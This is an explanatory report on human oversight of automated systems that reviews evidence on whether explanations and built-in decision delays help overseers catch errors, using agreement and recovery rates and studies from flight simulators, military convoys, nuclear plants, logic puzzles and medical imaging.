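# Effects of explanation and decision delay on human oversight of automated systems

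## What human oversight is and how error detection is measured

Human oversight means that a person monitors an automated system and has the power to correct or stop what it does. Hospitals, airlines, factories and software companies rely on it, and some laws now require it. For example, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that searches CT images of the head for bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist or emergency clinician then reads the images and either accepts the finding or overrules it. If the clinician accepts a wrong finding, a missed bleed is diagnosed late or not at all, and a false alarm may lead to an unnecessary intervention.

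People overseeing automated systems accept the systems' errors often enough to worry those who rely on human oversight as a safeguard. Designers and regulators commonly propose having the system explain its output or slowing the decision to give the person time to think. Researchers disagree about whether either remedy works, partly because they measure different things under similar names. In this report, "overseer" means anyone who monitors an automated system, although individual studies use "operator", "reviewer" or "supervisor".

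### Advising and supervising

In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) distinguish "AI as advisor", where a person decides with a system's help, from "human as supervisor", where the system decides and a person may intervene. For example, a clinician may diagnose from a scan with a tool's help, or the tool may sort patients by itself while a senior radiologist steps in only when something looks wrong. An AI advisor suits tasks at which person and machine are about equally good, since a much weaker human has little to add. Human supervision is more common where the machine is better on average and the person is there to handle anomalies. An advised person risks dropping a sound judgment of their own, while a supervisor who distrusts a good system risks making the results less accurate by intervening.

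Writers on governance often describe human oversight by where the person stands relative to "the loop". In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. Most laboratory experiments with explanations put people in the loop with an automated adviser, one case at a time. Someone who watches a software agent work through a long task is closer to on the loop, so results from one setting may not apply to the other.

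What does an overseer need in order to be any use? Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give four conditions:

- Causal power, meaning that the person can make a relevant difference. A factory robot may need a stop button. A broken stop button gives only a "pseudo-option", and so does a workplace that ignores the overseer's objections as a matter of course.
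- Epistemic access, meaning that the person knows enough about the risk and about what would avert it. They may be unsure about a good deal else.
- Self-control, meaning that the person can choose an action and follow through. If watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that any normal mind would wander, the overseer lacks it.
- Fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides high rankings of applicants of colour has the other three conditions and fails this one.

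On this account, an overseer can act quickly and still count as self-controlled, even when pressing the stop button by reflex milliseconds before a robot would injure a worker.

An explanation, if it helps, does so by improving the overseer's epistemic access. A delay can also improve epistemic access, and it can restore causal power when the overseer would otherwise have only a split second to override an output. Neither seems to do much for an overseer who is bored or unwilling.

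Sterz and colleagues describe the state of the overseer and deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" vague, because different settings need different amounts. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by its results, specifically whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. They name three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. In handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person spots an inadequate output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person intervenes on wrong outputs and leaves good ones alone, well enough that the person and system together outperform either alone. An overseer can get better at error detection without bringing the pair closer to synergy.

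### Automation bias and complacency

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote in *Ironies of Automation*, with chemical plants and cockpits in mind, that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the source instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper difficulty is that a company installs the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well, which Bainbridge called an "impossible task".

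That paper contains early forms of both modern remedies. Bainbridge argued that if a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods, criteria and a pace that the person can follow, even when this is technically inefficient. The concern with time came from the control room, where manual operators would arrive a quarter to half an hour before taking over to get a feel for the process. An operator who must take over suddenly has only minimal information to act on.

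Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, counted the mistakes people made in a flight simulator with and without an automated aid. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, eighty students each flew eight simulated flights, in which they tracked a moving target with a joystick, reported their position at points on a map and watched four gauges. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and recommended responses, while the rest had only their instruments. Those with the aid knew that it could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

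Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Researchers call such a miss an omission error, meaning that the person fails to act because the aid gave no prompt. Following a wrong instruction is a commission error, and the aided students made an average of 3.92 out of a possible six (65%). Both are forms of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for evidence oneself.

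The aid still helped overall. Aided students responded correctly to 88.67 of 100 events, against 83.68 for unaided students, because they did much better on the 88 events where the aid was right. Showing both the benefit and the bias therefore requires reporting the results for the twelve failures separately as well as the total.

A related term, complacency, means monitoring a system less closely than the situation calls for. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research and found that complacency arises when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not remove it. Heavy workload does not fully explain the problem, however. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, cite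 a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that also found automation bias in single-task work, such as reading computer-interpreted heart traces.

Jovchevski and colleagues also separate a weak form of the bias, in which people never consult the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know of it and follow the machine anyway. Their examples include the US Army's Patriot missile system in the 2003 Iraq War. Its operators had observed that the system was unreliable, yet they acted on its threat classifications and engaged friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. Extra time helps people with the weak form only if they use it to check the evidence, while people with the strong form need a reason to trust that evidence over the machine.

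People also make the opposite error. Those who have seen an algorithm make mistakes sometimes avoid or override it even when it outperforms them, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. A remedy that makes overseers generally more suspicious could replace one error with the other.

### What counts as an explanation or a delay

An explanation is anything shown with a system's output to indicate why the system produced it, such as the highlighted region on a head scan, a list of the factors that weighed most in a prediction, or a paragraph of written reasons. A bare probability is not an explanation, because it gives the system's confidence but not the reasons for the output. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, participants judged whether university students would graduate or drop out. The explanation listed the three facts about the student that best fitted the prediction and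 coloured them green or red in the data table. An explanation can reduce the time and effort an overseer needs to find out whether an output is right, but it can also increase them, because it takes time to read and uses working memory.

A decision delay is a pause that someone deliberately builds into the process. A slow computer or a long queue does not count. The pause can fall in three places:

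- Before the output appears. The clinician sees the scan at once but the tool's finding only after half a minute, and so has a chance to form a view that the finding has not coloured.
- Before acceptance. The finding is on the screen, but the button that confirms it stays inactive for a while.
- Before execution. The overseer has approved the action, or has let it pass, and it waits before taking effect. A payment that an AI agent has prepared might sit for ten minutes, during which anyone with the authority can cancel it.

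Bainbridge noted that manual shutdown is usable only if the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. Failures that develop within a few seconds, as in a pressurised-water reactor, need a reliable automatic response.

Delays are one type of cognitive forcing function, a step built into a decision to interrupt quick judgment. They appeal most to people who think overseers err by relying on intuition when they should deliberate. Another type requires overseers to commit to an answer before seeing the machine's. In the study by Spillner and colleagues, participants who had to answer first took an average of 16.4 minutes to finish, compared with 13.8 minutes for the rest. In comparisons like this, the groups differ in both how long they spend and what they do with the time.

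### Counting what overseers catch and what they spoil

An overseer faces outputs that are right and outputs that are wrong, and can go astray on either. Overreliance is accepting an output when it is wrong. Underreliance is rejecting an output when it is right. Two rates describe how well the overseer does:

- The agreement rate, A, is the share of correct outputs that the overseer accepts. Underreliance is what is left over, 1 − A.
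- The recovery rate, R, is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer rejects and replaces with the right answer.

Recovery requires reaching the right answer as well as rejecting the wrong one. A doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis but substitutes another wrong one has avoided overreliance but has not recovered. When only two answers are possible, rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one, so R equals one minus the rate of overreliance.

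Let p be the system's own accuracy. A share p of its outputs is right, and the overseer preserves a fraction A of those. A share 1 − p is wrong, and the overseer repairs a fraction R of those. The accuracy of person and system together is therefore

team accuracy = pA + (1 − p)R.

The formula assumes that rejecting a right output leads to a wrong result. If an overseer accepts everything, A = 1 and R = 0, and the team is exactly as accurate as the system. The team is more accurate than the system only if the overseer fixes more wrong outputs, (1 − p)R, than the number of right outputs they reject, p(1 − A).

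Oversight can lower accuracy even when the overseer corrects some errors. In a hypothetical example, a system is right 90% of the time, and its overseer accepts 95% of the correct outputs and corrects 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, the overseer keeps 855 of the 900 correct ones and corrects 30 of the 100 wrong ones. The team gets 88.5% right, compared with 90% for the system alone. A remedy then makes the overseer more careful, so that the overseer corrects 50% of the wrong outputs but accepts only 92% of the correct ones. The overseer now corrects 50 errors but keeps only 828 correct outputs, and team accuracy falls to 87.8%.

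This is because correct outputs outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so each point of agreement lost cancels nine points of recovery gained. If agreement (A) is 0.95, the overseer needs a recovery rate (R) of 0.45 to match the system's accuracy without oversight. If A is 0.92, the overseer needs an R of 0.72. The more accurate the system is, the more recovery is needed to offset each point of agreement lost.

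The same calculation works on experimental data. In Skitka's flight simulator study, students responded correctly to an average of 83.03 of the 88 events where the aid was right, and 5.64 of the 12 where it failed. In the study by Spillner and colleagues, the system was right on 11 of 15 cases. On average, participants accepted 73% of its suggestions, and 73% of their final answers were correct. Because there were only two possible answers, these averages imply an agreement rate (A) of about 0.82 when the system was right and a recovery rate (R) of about one half when it was wrong.

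| Case | p | A | R | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example, no remedy | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 88.5% |
| Invented example, with remedy | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 87.8% |
| Skitka, students with the aid | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 88.7% |
| Spillner and colleagues, all participants | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 73% |

In neither experiment did the people add much to what the machine would have scored alone.

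Accuracy is not always the right goal, because it gives equal weight to a missed haemorrhage and a false alarm, which no hospital would do. In the invented example, the remedy corrects 20 more errors per thousand outputs but causes 27 more correct outputs to be wrongly rejected. It is worthwhile if an uncorrected error does more than 1.35 times the harm of a wrongly rejected output, as it surely does in many dangerous settings. Readers can apply their own weights if a study reports A and R separately, but not if it reports only overreliance or only total accuracy.

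Spillner and colleagues use "agreement rate" for the share of all suggestions, correct or incorrect, that people accept. A high agreement rate in this sense may reflect a good system, an overseer who trusts it too readily, or a person who would have given the same answers without help.

### Why ratings cannot stand in for these measures

Asking people whether they trust a system, like it or feel sure of their decision is easier than planting errors and counting how many they catch. But a single trust rating does not distinguish accepting right outputs from accepting wrong ones. If trust rises and people accept more of everything, they accept more right outputs (A goes up) and reject fewer wrong ones (R goes down), and researchers cannot tell from the rating which change was larger.

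Ratings also predict behaviour poorly. Spillner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25 between reported trust and the share of suggestions people accepted, so differences in trust accounted for about 6% of the variation in acceptance. Participants who knew little about the subject reported less trust in the system but did not rely on it less.

The students in the flight simulator followed most of the aid's false instructions, although their answers on a questionnaire would have suggested scepticism. Skitka reports that they estimated the aid's reliability at about 82%, when it was 94% reliable both in announcing events and in giving correct instructions. Those who believed more strongly that the aid made them accurate tended to make more errors of both kinds. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a similar gap between answers and actions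 among professional pilots in simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Nearly all of them shut down an engine in response to a false fire message, but on the questionnaire afterwards they answered that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

Choosing a design by user satisfaction can even make oversight worse. Sterz and colleagues note that requiring people to think about a case for some time before they decide seems to reduce the influence of the machine's answer, but that people accept the system less readily with this requirement. A designer who relied on user approval would therefore remove it.

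Confidence also proves a poor measure of error detection in recent work with AI agents. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that produced correct code, code with a silent defect, or code that visibly failed its checks. Participants readily identified the faulty code when the failure was visible, but they often missed silent defects while feeling highly confident. Many had run generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and some found evidence of it but misread it. Dissanayake and colleagues therefore distinguish between how vigilant people feel, how much checking they visibly do, and whether that checking could reveal the problem. In earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI, one said that even a long exchange with an agent can be mindless if the person only replies "yes", "no" and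 "this did not work, fix this".

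## The case that explanations help people catch errors

An overseer who sees only a system's answer can compare it only with their own. Any mistake they share goes unnoticed, and when the answers differ, the overseer has to choose between them, usually knowing that the system is right more often. Reasons give the overseer something else to examine. Suppose a tool reports a bleed on a head scan and highlights the region behind the finding, but that region is the edge of the skull. The clinician can reject the finding because of this specific fault, without being the better diagnostician overall. Explanations can help in this way because spotting a bad step in an argument often takes less skill than producing a good argument.

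In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) gave the view that explanations help people catch errors its best-known form in human-factors research. They wanted people to accept more of the right recommendations and reject more of the wrong ones, so that the agreement rate and the recovery rate both rise. Supporters of this view do not necessarily want overseers to trust systems more, and Chen and colleagues expected trust to fall when a display reveals that a system is unreliable.

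### How an explanation could expose an error

An explanation can lead to a correction only if the error is visible in it and the overseer reads it, recognises the error and acts.

Some errors don't show up in an explanation. A tool that highlights suspect regions of a scan can help a clinician spot its false alarms, but when it misses a bleed it highlights nothing, so the clinician has no faulty step to find. A wrong answer can also come with reasons that are all true. If a system predicts that a student will drop out and cites low grades, the grades may really be low and the student may still graduate.

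Operators may not have time to read an explanation. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, people used automated advice to assign unmanned vehicles to missions and had either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. Displays that showed more about the advice helped them use it more accurately, but did not make up for the accuracy they lost under the shorter limit.

People who do read an explanation may judge it by the wrong features. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) examined teams that answered questions with AI help. A language model rated the explanations on how well the AI had understood the question and how coherent its reasoning was, and both ratings predicted whether the AI was right. The teams relied more on surface signals, such as whether the explanation contained quotations.

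Finally, an overseer who has found a fault must be willing to overrule the machine and must know the right answer to use instead. The Patriot operators who knew their system was unreliable but followed it anyway failed at this step.

An explanation leads to a correction only if all four steps succeed. If each step succeeds 80% of the time once the earlier ones have succeeded, explanations lead to a correction for 0.8⁴ of wrong outputs, or about 41%. So an experiment that finds no benefit does not by itself show that people ignored the explanations. They may have read explanations that did not reveal the error.

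### Vehicle operators and nuclear plant crews

Chen and colleagues were writing for the US Army Research Laboratory about operators who supervise software agents and robots, often without understanding what these are doing or why. Their model builds on the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is around them, understands what it means and foresees what will happen next. A transparent display supports this with three levels of information:

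- the agent's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes;
- its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account;
- the outcome it expects, with the chance of success and any uncertainty.

When time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. Chen and colleagues also expected transparency to have a drawback, because more information on the screen gives the operator more to read and process.

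*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the model on people directing a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered a second as a fallback. Every participant completed three blocks of eight missions, with a different amount of information in each block. The agent's recommendation was wrong in three out of eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

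*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reports that participants correctly rejected 67% of the agent's wrong recommendations when it showed its reasons, 12 percentage points more than when it showed only its plan. This rose to 81% when the agent also stated what it was unsure of, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. Participants also accepted more of the correct recommendations, and neither their workload nor their response time increased. However, the information in the explanations was always accurate, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents whose stated reasons are wrong.

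A related experiment found that adding one detail to an explanation could undo most of its benefit. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) had 60 people supervise a simulated convoy of three vehicles while also watching for threats and answering messages. An agent suggested 18 route changes, six of them wrong. One group of 20 saw only the suggestion. Another also saw the reason, such as dense fog in the area, and a third saw the reason and how many hours ago it had been reported. People who saw only the suggestion accepted an average of 3.25 of the six wrong ones. Those who also saw the reason accepted 1.14, but those who saw both the reason and the time since it was reported accepted 2.65.

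The table shows both sets of results as agreement and recovery rates. In both experiments the operator had only two options, so every correct rejection was also a recovery.

| Task and display | Agreement | Recovery | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmanned vehicles, plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Unmanned vehicles, with reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Unmanned vehicles, with reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |
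| Convoy, suggestion only | 93% | 46% | 78% |
| Convoy, with reason | 91% | 81% | 87% |
| Convoy, with reason and age of report | 94% | 56% | 82% |

The agent's reason, such as avoiding fog, presumably helped so much in the convoy task because operators could compare that one claim with messages from a commander confirming or denying activity along the route. The age of the report was harder to use because operators were not told how many hours made a report too old. Wright and colleagues blame this ambiguity for the return of complacency. In their second experiment, operators received information about both the current and alternative routes, and the agent's reasons had little effect on how many wrong suggestions they accepted.

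In the first convoy experiment, the group that caught the most errors also gave the agent the lowest combined score for usability and trust, 56.25, compared with 62.75 from the group that saw no reasons. Supporters of transparency would hope for this result when an agent is wrong a third of the time, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that explanations work only by persuading people to trust the agent.

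*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed operating crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. In two of them, the displays showed what the plant's interlocks, controllers and protection systems were doing, and the crews performed better. In the third, the automation carried out whole procedures itself and a separate display presented it as an agent, but the benefit did not reappear. This weakens the case for extending the transparency principle to software agents, which are much more like the automation in the third experiment than like an interlock.

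Reviewers of this research have been lukewarm. Bhaskara reviewed five studies and concluded that showing an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but that adding predictions and uncertainty sometimes made it worse. In one study, operators who also saw predicted consequences used more fuel than those who saw only the reasoning. Workload did not rise in any of the three studies that measured it. In theory, transparency helps by giving operators a more accurate picture of how the agent works, but none of the five studies tested whether it did.

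Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) were harsher in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, where they considered Chen's model neither verified nor validated. Even designers in the laboratory that invented the model had put different content at the same level, so two experiments on "level 2" might test different things.

Skraaning and colleagues use the Boeing 737 MAX to caution against hiding automation. The aircraft had software that pushed its nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb. The manual did not mention the software, and nothing in the cockpit showed when it was active. In two fatal accidents, false sensor readings triggered it, and the pilots fought against it. Yet electronic stability control in cars also works silently, and it saves thousands of lives a year. Skraaning and colleagues also warn that a display showing everything will almost certainly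 overload its operators. Because the Boeing pilots were not told even that the system was acting, the case supports disclosing automation's activity more clearly than it supports explaining the reasons for it.

Later experiments complicate the claim that transparency improves performance by helping people find faults. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) found that people with more transparent displays decided faster and checked the automation less. This is a benefit if the display makes some checking unnecessary, but a problem if people have merely become less careful. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) studied a simplified ship-collision task. Telling participants beforehand which features of the situation the aid used made them follow its advice more and perform better. Showing confidence estimates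 with each recommendation did not help. The gain from the instructions came from greater compliance with an imperfect aid, not from catching its errors.

### Logic questions and visual puzzles

Language models can write an argument for almost any answer, so researchers can test whether explanations help people with reasoning problems. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports one experiment with logic questions and two with visual puzzles. Written explanations improved accuracy only on the logic questions.

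In the logic experiment, 80 people each answered ten questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They all saw ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were right and four wrong. One group of 20 saw only the answers. The others also saw either ChatGPT-5's written explanations, explanations by human experts, or the probability that ChatGPT-5 gave to each option. With p fixed at 0.6, the team-accuracy formula becomes 0.6A + 0.4R, which reproduces the reported accuracies.

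| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreement (A) | Recovery (R) | 0.6A + 0.4R | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% | 48.5% |
| AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% | 47.0% |

AI explanations raised accuracy by 24 percentage points, and the group that saw them was the only one to do better than the AI alone. That group accepted more correct answers and corrected more wrong ones, as Chen and colleagues would want, but about 16 of the 24 points came from accepting correct answers and only 8 from correcting wrong ones. Each group faced 80 wrong answers. People who saw no explanation corrected 22 of them, and people who saw the AI's explanations corrected 38, still fewer than half.

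If their two rates stayed the same with a better system, the overseers who saw explanations would improve on the AI only while its accuracy was below about 81%. For the group without explanations, the threshold is about 42%. Explanations therefore widen the range in which a human check improves accuracy, but even the higher threshold is below the accuracy that many organisations would demand before deploying a system.

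Each group had only 20 people. Even if all 80 responses to wrong answers in a group were independent, which they were not, the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point gain in recovery would run from about 5 to 35 points. Cohen and colleagues print the same test statistic for differences in recovery and in accuracy, which suggests a copying error, and they report pairwise comparisons only for accuracy. The gain in accuracy is therefore better supported than the gain in recovery. No group worked without AI, so nobody knows how many of the corrected questions people would have got right by themselves.

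The visual experiments used Raven-style matrices, which are grids of patterns with one panel missing. People choose the missing panel from eight candidates. In one experiment, 27 people gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could revise, then saw an explanation and could revise again. The explanation was either a written rationale or a heatmap of the parts of the image that influenced the AI. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after people saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Average confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed when people saw the AI's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after they saw the explanation.

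A further 100 people took part in the other puzzle experiment, in five groups of 20. Those without AI solved 24.6% of the puzzles. The four groups with AI solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them. People who saw written explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for those who saw its probabilities. The differences in correction rates across the groups were not statistically significant (p = .055), so this is at most weak evidence that explanations hide errors. The group with explanations also accepted more of the AI's correct answers, 84.2% against 75.8%, so by the formula the two groups' accuracy differs by only 3.5 points.

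Another weakness of the comparison is that people in different groups may have faced different AI mistakes, some easier to spot than others. The written explanations accompanied answers from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the probabilities and heatmaps accompanied answers from another model, DCNet. The group that saw only answers got half from each model. Cohen and colleagues also chose the puzzles separately for each condition so that the AI would be right on six of ten.

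A simple rule did better than any of the groups. It accepted the AI's answer when the AI's most probable option led the runner-up by more than 10 percentage points, and otherwise kept the person's answer. Applied to the responses of people who saw probabilities, it would have been right 69.5% of the time. For these puzzles, choosing which cases to leave to a person seems more promising than explaining all of them.

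The April 2026 version of the paper, which had a different title, presented the results as a "persuasion paradox", in which fluent explanations make people more confident and more reliant without making the team more accurate. The August version instead concludes that the right kind of support depends on the task. The later reading fits the data better, because explanations did well on the logic questions and the differences on the puzzles were uncertain.

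### Why some explanations are easier to check

A logic question contains nearly everything a reader needs to judge an argument about it. When an explanation restates a premise and draws an inference, the reader can check the premise against the question's text. If only one answer follows from the text, a complete argument for any other answer must misread a premise or make a bad inference, even if the written reasons have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. A short explanation can still leave out the faulty step, which may be one reason people missed more than half the errors.

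A written rationale for a visual pattern is harder to check. If it states that the number of triangles increases by one along each row, the reader has to count the triangles in every row, then check whether size, shading or position follows some other rule. Even a correct rule may leave several candidates, and ruling them out more or less requires solving the puzzle, which most people could not do alone. The April version of the paper similarly points to working memory, since readers must turn a sequence of words into a spatial image, whereas with a verbal problem they can concentrate on checking. A heatmap gives the reader even less to check, because it shows where the model was sensitive to the image but contains no claim about the pattern that could be false.

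Cohen and colleagues did not test this account directly, and their tasks differed in other ways. They asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on each of the four options in the logic questions, but only for reasons for the chosen answer in the puzzles. Participants with logic questions may have benefited from seeing the alternatives discussed, as they might from an explanation that argues both sides. The expert explanations came from an earlier study, in which the researchers wrote the arguments for wrong options themselves and matched them in tone and length to the arguments for right ones. That would tend to remove clues that an argument is bad, which could explain why the experts' explanations did less well than the AI's.

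A better test would keep the puzzles and the AI's mistakes the same and change only the form of the explanation, for example by drawing the proposed rule on the grid instead of describing it in words. If people then caught more errors, the problem would be translating words into images. If they did not, the puzzles may be too hard for most people to check, whatever the format.

The operator experiments fit the same account, because in both the overseer had separate evidence about something in the explanation. Operators in the convoy task could compare the agent's reason with a message from their commander, and those directing unmanned vehicles had intelligence reports relevant to the plan. The effort of making the comparison also matters, and Vasconcelos and colleagues treat it as the main reason people do or do not check. But even when checking takes little effort, people need evidence to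 check against. A clinician can look at the highlighted part of a scan and see whether there is blood, while someone reviewing a prediction that a student will drop out can confirm every grade on the list and still not know whether the student will graduate.

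## The case that explanations persuade people instead of informing them

Researchers who think that explanations mainly persuade argue that overseers who have nothing to check an explanation against judge it by its form when deciding whether to accept the output. A system that gives reasons seems competent, and more so if its prose is clear and confident. Language models write fluently whether their answers are right or wrong, so they seem about as competent in both cases, and their explanations lead people to accept more right answers and more wrong ones.

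Explanations can persuade even diligent, sensible people without informing them. A colleague who can explain a judgment is usually more likely to be right than one who cannot, because producing a good explanation takes knowledge. People therefore have good reason to follow the better-explained advice, but this habit stops working with a machine that can produce a plausible explanation for any answer.

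### How persuasion differs from better judgment

Persuasion and real insight both raise the agreement rate, but persuasion lowers the recovery rate and insight raises it.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, puts a number on each change. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses it to compare ways of presenting AI advice, and the formulas carry over to oversight. Let A be the agreement rate, as before, and F the share of wrong outputs accepted, which is 1 − R when only two answers are possible. Then

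d′ = Z(A) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(A) + Z(F)]

where Z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so that Z(0.5) is 0 and Z(0.84) is about 1. Discrimination, d′, is zero for someone who accepts right and wrong outputs equally often. The criterion, c, falls as a person becomes readier to accept anything.

Suppose an overseer accepts 80% of correct outputs and 60% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 0.59. A purely persuasive explanation lowers c but leaves d′ unchanged. If the overseer then accepts 90% of correct outputs, they also accept about 76% of wrong ones, and the recovery rate drops from 40% to 24%. With an informative explanation, the overseer might accept 90% of correct outputs but only 45% of wrong ones.

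Persuasion can still raise total accuracy. If the system in this example is right 80% of the time, total accuracy rises from 72% to 77%, although the persuaded overseer catches fewer errors. If the system is right half the time, total accuracy falls from 60% to 57%. Persuasion raises total accuracy only when the system is right more than about 61% of the time. Higher total accuracy therefore does not show that the overseer has become better at finding errors.

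### Experiments and reviews up to 2024

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) made the persuasion argument influential. Participants each judged whether 50 reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 LSAT questions, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The similar accuracy matters because if an AI is much better than the person, anything that makes people follow it will raise their scores. The AI's recommendations improved accuracy, but adding explanations didn't improve it further. People who saw explanations were more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

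Cohen and colleagues also used LSAT questions, and explanations from ChatGPT-5 increased both agreement and recovery in their study. So even with the same kind of question, the result depends on who or what writes the explanations and what the comparison group sees.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations would help clinicians notice that a model was deliberately biased. They gave 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were. Some of the AI predictions shown to clinicians came from a model with a built-in bias, such as diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The heatmaps explaining that model's predictions highlighted parts of the chest X-ray irrelevant to the disease.

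Without AI, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between these two drops was −2.7 to 7.2 points. *AI Consilium* (2026), which tests language models as a source of medical second opinions, cites this result as a warning about overreliance.

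The heatmaps showed that the biased model was relying on the wrong part of the image, and most clinicians did not use this evidence. But the heatmaps did not make them follow the biased model more, and an ordinary model improved their accuracy slightly more with heatmaps (4.4 points) than without them (2.9 points). The experiment is therefore good evidence that explanations can fail to inform people, but not that they persuade them.

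Reviews of many experiments have the same limitation. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, and AI explanations made no detectable difference to performance. Persuasion would produce this result if gains when the AI was right cancelled losses when it was wrong, but so would people ignoring the explanations.

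*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) addresses the question more directly by separating cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong. It reviews 68 studies of saliency maps, the technical name for such heatmaps. When people classified images themselves with the AI's help, the maps helped mostly when the AI was right, as expected if explanations persuade people. When their task was to assess the AI, for example by predicting its answers or detecting its biases, the maps helped mostly when it was wrong.

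If this pattern holds more widely, explanations may help overseers more when they audit the system than when they use it to decide a case correctly. The evidence for this is indirect, since the two kinds of task also differ in other ways. Many of the studies also found that explanations had no benefit or even did harm.

Whether an explanation increases acceptance also depends on its content. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants followed 62.0% of wrong recommendations without explanations, 62.5% with explanations based on the features of the case, and 70.9% with predicted outcomes as explanations.

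### Fluent reasons from language models

If fluent explanations persuade people, a written paragraph should sway them more than a heatmap. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* with 623 members of the public, who judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten of the 12 images each person saw. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from the language model GPT-4V.

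The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, between people's judgments without AI and with it. The middle columns show the changes in the agreement rate and the recovery rate.

| Shown with the image | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
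| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The displays that helped most when the AI was right also did the most damage when it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, written explanations caused a larger loss than the bare prediction, and the difference was statistically significant (p = .035). Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, the advantage of written explanations over the other kinds was most noticeable among explanations rated as poor, which is hard to explain if people were following the medical argument.

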